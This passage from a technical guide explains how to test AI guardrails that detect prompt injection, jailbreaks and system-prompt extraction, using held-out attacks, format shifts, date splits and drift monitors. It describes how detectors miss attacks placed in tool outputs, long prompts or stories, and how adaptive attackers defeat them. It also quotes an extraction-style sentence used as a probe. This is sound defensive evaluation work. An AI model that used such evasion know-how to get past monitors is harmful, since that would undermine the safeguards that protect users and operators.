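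Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, held out both parts separately. They studied attacks that make a model reveal confidential text it has been given. In the main experiment, the confidential texts were 212 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant, and the attacks came from a pool of 83 templates. They set aside 30% of the texts and 30% of the templates, which gave four test sets:

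| | Known attacks | New attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known texts | 3,197 examples | 7,104 examples |
| New texts | 6,912 examples | 3,072 examples |

The training set and the first test set both came from the cell that combined known texts with known attacks. This design left only 38.7% of all examples for training.

Their detector, LeakGauge, adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the end of the input. It records the probability that the language model assigns to each word of that sentence, and a small classifier turns those probabilities into a risk score. A simpler version leaves out the sentence and uses the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input itself. (A token is a word or part of one.) The table gives the AUC of both on two models:

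| Test set | Simple version, Llama-3.1-8B | LeakGauge, Llama-3.1-8B | Simple version, Gemma-4-E4B | LeakGauge, Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known texts, known attacks | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| New texts, known attacks | 0.961 | 0.980 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Known texts, new attacks | 0.611 | 0.977 | 0.744 | 0.958 |
| New texts, new attacks | 0.624 | 0.975 | 0.733 | 0.953 |

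On Gemma, a developer with only a random split would have chosen the simple version, and testing on new texts would have supported that choice. But the simple version was far behind on new attacks. Across the eleven models, it had the higher AUC on four in the ordinary test and on none with new attacks.

The four results also suggest that collecting more attack templates might help the simple version, but more system prompts wouldn't, because it already works on new ones. The bank could build the same grid with topics (cards, loans, other people's accounts) on one side and techniques (role-play, encoding, false authority) on the other. It would also need varied harmless messages. All the harmless queries in the system-prompt experiment came from one collection of search questions, so the AUCs don't show how LeakGauge handles a customer's innocent question about what the assistant's instructions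 are.

### Familiar attacks in a new format

A guardrail can also fail because the text around an attack is unfamiliar. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate AI agents, whose tools return structured records. For harmless examples, Liu replayed the agents' correct tool calls with no attack present. The table shows the share of attacks that two of the detectors caught when the threshold flagged 1% of each benchmark's harmless examples.

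| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's training data include 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. None of the BIPIA attacks in Liu's test were among them, so by the usual standard the 95.1% is a fair result on held-out attacks. But PIGuard had trained on emails and tables similar to those around the test attacks. Horizon-Labs trained on text like the output of agents' tools, and Liu found none of the test attacks in that part of its training data.

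PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu put the attacks inside τ-bench tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing a new one. The second figure is rough because only nine attacks were new, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard catch it in a new format.

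At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message that only confirmed a password change. If the operator stopped a task whenever this happened, 59.8% of the tasks would fail. Detectors with many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to have many on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. For recall, the share of attacks caught, the correlation was 0.28. If the bank has no tool outputs of its own yet, it can probably use a similar public benchmark to predict which detectors will raise many false alarms, but the benchmark's ranking by recall isn't reliable.

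### From short prompts to long ones

Length is also part of the format. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and some conversations, because training on long prompts takes a lot of compute. They then tested these probes on long prompts, which surround a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

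| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
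| Highest-scoring single tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

A test on short prompts would have shown little difference between these probes. The plain average fails on long prompts because a request of 1,000 tokens makes up only about 0.1% of a prompt of 900,000, so the harmless code almost entirely determines the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but that wasn't enough. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute.

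The ten-token windows came close to that result without any long training prompts. The published percentages fit a test with about 230 long attacks, so the two probes missed roughly seven and three of them, a difference that could be due to chance. But Kramár and colleagues designed the new probes to handle long prompts, so the 3.03% doesn't measure how well they would do on a format nobody had thought of.

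The last row shows why a format test needs harmless examples. That probe caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, because a prompt with 900,000 tokens has many chances for a single token to score high.

To separate format from content, the researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks, those built around requests that also appeared in the short training data. Otherwise, a probe might have caught a long attack because its training data included the same request.

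### Too pessimistic or too optimistic

Developers can fairly object that LODO tests guardrails nobody releases. The released guardrail trains on every source, including those LODO leaves out, so it should do better on traffic that resembles any of them. How much this matters depends on the product. If a company's guardrail has trained on its own customers' emails, the 0.8% false positive rate on Enron emails is the better guide. The 17.4% rate under LODO is more relevant to a company that plans to add email to its product next month and has no emails to train on.

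LODO can also understate how far performance drops in real use. Fomin warns that this happens when the sources share methods, as the two sets of harmful requests seem to. Duplicates across sources have the same effect. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples, all harmless prompts, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so the probes had been trained on some of the "unseen" harmless text. Future attacks may also be unlike those in any of the 17 datasets.

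So a LODO result can't be corrected by a fixed amount in either direction. It estimates how well a training method works on a source that differs from the others about as much as they differ from one another. A developer who wants to test the released guardrail itself can permanently keep a few sources out of training, as Zizzo and colleagues did with nine datasets. That takes only one round of training, but the result depends heavily on which sources the developer keeps out. The bank could use LODO to choose between training methods, then train the final guardrail on all but one of its sources and test it on the remaining one.

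| Split | What is new in the test | Decision it informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random or group split | The examples | Whether the guardrail has learned to handle its own sources |
| LODO | The source | Whether to use the guardrail in a new product before collecting data there |
| Attack-type hold-out | The technique | How much other protection to keep until examples of a new attack arrive |
| Format hold-out | The form or length of the input | Whether to switch the guardrail on for tool outputs or long documents without retraining |
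| Request-by-technique grid | Either or both | Whether to collect more topics or more techniques |

For the false positive rate among the bank's current customers, none of these is as good as a random sample of their real messages.

### Attackers who adapt

In all these tests, the attacks are fixed before the guardrail sees them. A real attacker can revise a blocked prompt and try again. Even if a guardrail catches 95% of attacks of a type it never trained on, an attacker who tries 50 variations has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the guardrail's mistakes are independent. In practice, variations on one prompt tend to fail together, which lowers that chance, but the attacker also learns from each failure, which raises it.

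Even one round of deliberate rewriting can make attacks much harder to detect. The ten-token-window probe in the Gemini study missed 2.41% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42.46% when the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack in a story instead. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the probe. Liu describes the recall figures for the 15 detectors as upper limits because attacks can adapt to those detectors too.

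A guardrail that does poorly on a held-out source or attack type is therefore weak, but one that does well may still fail against a determined attacker. To find out, the bank would have to let people or programs attack the finished guardrail, see its decisions, and keep trying.

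## Testing on later traffic and replacing an aged test set

A developer with dated examples can test a guardrail on real changes in its traffic by training it on older messages and testing it on newer ones. Holding out a source or an attack type only imitates those changes. The dates have to be recorded from the start. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks are a single snapshot, and no split of a snapshot can reveal drift.

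### Splitting by date

Suppose the bank's assistant opened in January, and it can take a month to confirm that a message was part of a fraud.

1. Sort the messages by the time the customer sent them.
2. Pick a cut-off, the day on which the guardrail would have gone live.
3. Train the guardrail and choose its threshold using only messages whose labels the bank already had on that day.
4. Test it on the month after the cut-off, once that month's labels are complete.
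5. Move the cut-off forward a month and repeat.

| Cut-off | Train on | Choose the threshold on | Gap | Test on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1 | January to April | May | June | July |
| August 1 | January to May | June | July | August |
| September 1 | January to June | July | August | September |

The gap is needed because on July 1 the bank wouldn't yet know which of June's messages were fraudulent. It also keeps conversations that run past midnight on the cut-off date from overlapping both the training and test periods. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data on attacks against industrial control systems, warns that such overlaps can leak information even when the split is by date, and that tuning a threshold on the test period can too.

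Late labels also cause errors when the test traffic is too recent. If the bank tests on July's messages on August 1, it will label unconfirmed frauds harmless and count a guardrail's correct flags on them as false positives. Dropping the unconfirmed cases would leave mostly frauds that were quick to confirm. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) had a similar problem. Its data covered only finished trials, so a split by start date filled the newest part with short ones, and the researchers split by completion date instead. The bank can wait a month before testing on July's messages.

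*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which forecasts which software flaws attackers will exploit, uses the same moving cut-off. Its main drawback, the paper notes, is that it can't use all the data for testing, unlike cross-validation. In the table above, no message from before July is used for testing. Results are worth reporting separately for each month because an average can hide a bad month. Retraining doesn't remove the need for monthly results, since *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained malware classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

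A split by date should treat related examples differently from a group split. If attackers used a jailbreak template in March and again in July, a group split would keep all the copies in the same set. A split by date should leave each copy where its date puts it, because by July a real guardrail would have trained on the March copies. The bank can report recall separately for July attacks that have a near-copy in the training data and for those that don't.

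### What a shuffled split hides

Suppose a new jailbreak template appears in September and the bank logs 100 uses of it by December. A random 80/20 split of the year's data puts about 80 of them in training. The test then measures how well the guardrail catches the attack after training on about 80 examples of it, but when the attack first appeared, the guardrail had been trained on none.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured this effect on reader comments that moderators at a German newspaper had accepted or rejected. They trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 to November 2019, and another on an equally large random sample from the whole period up to June 2020. They tested both on the same later comments, which were in neither training set.

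| Month of the test comments | F1, trained on earlier comments | F1, trained on shuffled dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |
| All eight months | 0.590 | 0.632 |

The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in comments from March and April 2020. The shuffled classifier had trained on some comments from those months, but the other classifier's training data contained nothing about the pandemic. The later comments were probably also harder to classify, since the shuffled classifier's F1 fell too.

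These classifiers used only the frequencies of 3,000 words and phrases as input. A guardrail built on a language model probably handles new vocabulary better, though not necessarily a new attack technique.

Whether the test data comes before or after the training data also matters. When Justen and colleagues trained on one four-month period and tested on a later one, F1 dropped by as much as 0.31. When they tested on an earlier one, F1 dropped little or not at all, perhaps because news coverage keeps referring back to old stories. Testing on older data would therefore miss most of the drop that occurs on later data.

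### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues measured the same kind of decline in guardrails, using the dated collection described earlier, which has about 3,900 jailbreaks from late February to December 2023. They trained a detector, based on a small Llama model, on the first month and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried retraining the detector every week without new human labels. Each week, the current version labelled all of that week's prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. They used the retrained version the following week. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, and retraining on true labels did no better.

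Self-training works as long as new jailbreaks look enough like old ones for the current version to label them correctly. If it misses one, the jailbreak enters the training data as a harmless prompt, and the next version learns to let it through. The method was much less effective when the first detector had only a week of labelled data. These are the shares of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

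| Retraining | With its own labels | With true labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save computation, also failed. Retraining on the most uncertain half of the data gave 97.8% recall at a 1% false positive rate, slightly below the 98.0% of the detector that was never retrained.

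There are good reasons to think the 0.3% is too optimistic for real traffic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are a simulation. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten a day. They chose about half in proportion to each template's total votes and half in proportion to how fast it was gaining votes, then attached a different harmful request to each. Votes show what the site's visitors liked, which may differ from what people used. Each template also appears about 40 times on average, so most of the test consists of templates the detector has already had a chance to learn. (Most of the other jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, after the relabelling described earlier.)

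Almost all the jailbreaks also come from different sources than the harmless prompts, so the detector may have learned to recognise the source.

The attackers in this stream also never respond to the detector. The retrained detector caught only 12% of prompts from GCG, whose computer-generated strings are nothing like the jailbreaks in the collection. A second method from the same paper caught 59%. It looks for prompts that got a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. At a 1% false positive rate, it raises too many false alarms to label training data automatically, but it could find new attacks for people to label.

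So the experiment is good evidence that an unchanged detector gets worse within months. It is weaker evidence that a guardrail can maintain itself.

### Monitoring the guardrail's scores

Labeling is slow and expensive, so operators would like a warning that doesn't need labels. Leong's monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a guardrail's latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and taking the 97th percentile of the highest values from each stream.

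The main experiment had 800 runs, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. Leong counted a detection as validated if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a parallel stream without a change. That happened in 694 runs, the 86.8% mentioned earlier. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so the other 106 were false alarms rather than missed changes. With the shorter window, validated alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

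False alarms were a bigger problem on traffic that resembled production. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams, the 5.4-fold increase mentioned earlier. Recalibration lowered it to 2.6%.

For long-running services, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which moves forward with the traffic. This should reduce false alarms from harmless changes, but any slow decline in recall will also become part of the reference.

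An alarm means that the scores have changed, which can happen without a fall in accuracy. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm. Leong took 22 attacks that one of the guardrails had wrongly given low scores and ran them through that guardrail's monitor. The monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores were similar to those of harmless prompts.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar blind spot in ordinary data. The researchers trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. Toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. The classifier's average score and the share of comments it flagged each moved by only about 0.1 points, and a monitor that compared the texts raised no alarm either. The researchers could detect the rise only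 because they had labels. The rise may overstate the loss of accuracy, since recall on the new comments was still 84.5%, close to the 85% target used to set the threshold. Part of the rise could come from a larger share of toxic comments in the newer sample.

Rare attacks are hard to detect. In one of Leong's simulations, the changed prompts had to make up about 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them 80% of the time, but at most 0.2% of the bank's messages are harmful.

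### Estimating correctness without new labels

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds two small probes to an existing guardrail to monitor its accuracy more directly. Both read the guardrail's internal activity and estimate the probability that its decision is right under the operator's own policy. One handles messages the guardrail passed, where the only possible error is a miss, and the other handles messages it flagged, where the only possible error is a false positive. The operator trains the probes on labelled examples, after which they can produce an estimate for each new message without labels.

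If the estimates are calibrated, meaning that decisions given a 90% chance of being right are right 90% of the time, their average equals the share of right decisions. With $S$ for the estimate, $Y$ for the guardrail's decision and $A = 1$ when that decision is right,

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y=y] = \Pr(A=1 \mid Y=y).$$

Suppose the bank's guardrail passes 9,840 messages, with an average estimated chance of 99.8% that each decision is correct, and flags 160, with an average of 15%. That implies about 20 missed attacks, 24 correct flags and 136 false positives, so recall is about 55% and the false positive rate is about 1.4%.

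The bank calibrated the probes on old traffic, so a new kind of attack might also get 99.8%, and the calculation would then count it as a correct pass. Sandoval and Topcu therefore monitor changes in the estimates. They count how many decisions have an estimated chance of being right below 50% and below 95%, and the alarm goes off when either count stays above its usual level for long enough.

They tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated campaigns. In each, they mixed messages from a harm category missing from the probes' training data into recorded traffic, raising the category's share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 messages. They ran each campaign ten times. All 100 runs raised an alarm, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 messages from the new category had arrived. On traffic with no campaign, 14 of 90 runs raised a false alarm.

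A simple monitor of the guardrail's scores, like Leong's, did almost as well. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. On this evidence, the probes give slightly earlier warnings but more false alarms. They also require access to the guardrail's internal activity, which a bank that buys its guardrail as an online service won't have.

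The method still needed labels after every alarm. The researchers labeled 300 recent messages, retrained the probes, and checked them on another 300. A repair passed if recall was at most 5 points lower, and the share of harmless messages blocked at most 5 points higher, than before the campaign. If it failed, the researchers could label more, up to 1,500 messages in total. Repairs passed in 79 of 100 cases, and the median across all 100 was 600 labels. In the other 21, the next step would have been to retrain the guardrail itself. The standard was modest, since a repair could pass without improving recall. Among the 79 accepted repairs, recall on the check improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8.

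Labels were also missing when no alarm went off, which is when they might have mattered most. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of campaigns, one after another, and each repaired campaign became part of normal traffic. Two of the series ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, and without labels the researchers couldn't tell whether the guardrail was missing those attacks. An operator can avoid this by labelling some traffic every month, whether or not an alarm goes off.

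### A fixed set and a rolling sample

The bank needs two kinds of test data, one to check whether a new version of the guardrail is better than the last and one to measure how often the current version makes mistakes on current traffic.

The bank can answer the first question with a fixed test set. This could contain the 400 harmful and 6,000 harmless messages from earlier. The bank would test every version of the guardrail on them before release and never use them for training. This matters most when the bank updates the guardrail for a new threat, since Mo and colleagues warn that such updates can make a model worse at detecting older threats. The bank should therefore compare recall between versions for each category of harm as well as overall.

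A fixed test set becomes outdated as new jailbreaks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail that its developers updated six times using live traffic, notes that the usual benchmarks don't expand to include new ones. A guardrail can keep the same score on these benchmarks for years while missing more and more of the jailbreaks users send.

The bank draws a new sample each month to estimate current error rates. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the guardrail flags 3,200 of 200,000 messages in a month, and 450 of the 500 flagged messages that are labelled turn out to be harmless. The false positive rate is then about 1.44%, give or take 0.04 points, which is precise enough to track from month to month.

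Recall is much harder to track. If reviewers also label 1,000 unflagged messages in a month and find no attacks, recall could still be as low as 35%. Combining six months like this would raise that lower limit to about 77%, assuming nothing changed in between. Using scores to choose which messages to label helps, as before. The bank should also test the guardrail on every new attack it hears about from its own reviewers or other companies, without waiting for one to appear in the sample.

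If the false positive rate rises in the monthly sample, the bank can run the previous version of the guardrail on the same messages, as with the sealed test set, to find out whether the traffic or the update caused the increase.

### Moving old test messages into training

After a few months, the bank will have thousands of labelled messages that could improve the guardrail. They can go into training under these rules:

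1. Report the month's error rates first.
2. Move related messages together, using the groups from the group split.
3. Choose the groups at random, or move the whole month.
4. Keep a random fifth of each month's groups out of training permanently, so that later versions can be tested on that month.
5. Record which versions trained on which messages, and never test a version on messages it trained on.
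6. Use only human labels in the test data, even if the guardrail trains on its own.

The third rule is the easiest to break, because engineers want to train on the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail missed 40 of 400 attacks. If the bank moves those 40 into training and tests on the other 360, the current version's recall is 100%, and any new version can only match it or look worse.

Difficult examples may still be useful for training. Xin and colleagues updated their classifier with 800 examples, mostly ones it was likely to get wrong, and recall on the newer Civil Comments data rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. With 800 random examples, half of them toxic, recall reached 85.0%. The comparison is weak because the published rates imply that about half of the test comments were toxic in the run with difficult examples, but a third in the run with random ones. A bank can try this by searching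 for difficult messages in its log outside the monthly sample.

### When to rebuild the fixed set

The bank should decide in advance what will make it rebuild the fixed set:

- The content policy changes. If only one rule is different, relabelling the affected messages may be enough.
- The product changes, for example with a new language, a new group of customers or a tool that retrieves documents. For a guardrail that reads answers, a new model behind the assistant counts too.
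- The share of real messages with no close example in the set reaches 10%, twice what the coverage check would find if the set matched traffic.
- The false positive rates on the fixed set and the monthly sample differ by more than the bank's margin of 0.3 points for two months in a row.

The bank's current test set gives a false positive rate of 1%, while the monthly sample gives 1.44%. If next month's figures are similar, the set will be due for replacement under the last rule.

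Policy changes are easy to overlook because the people who make them may not know that a test set exists. Justen and colleagues give the example of a newspaper manager who decides to reject fewer comments. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a company's system in which each new guardrail version is a configuration change that a colleague has to review. The bank could require every such change to name its policy version and test set, so that a reviewer would notice a mismatch.

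Before the bank retires the old test set, it should run the current guardrail on both the old and new sets. Suppose the current version has a false positive rate of 1% on the old set and 1.5% on the new one. If the next version gets 1.2% on the new set, it is an improvement, but it would look worse if compared with last year's 1%.
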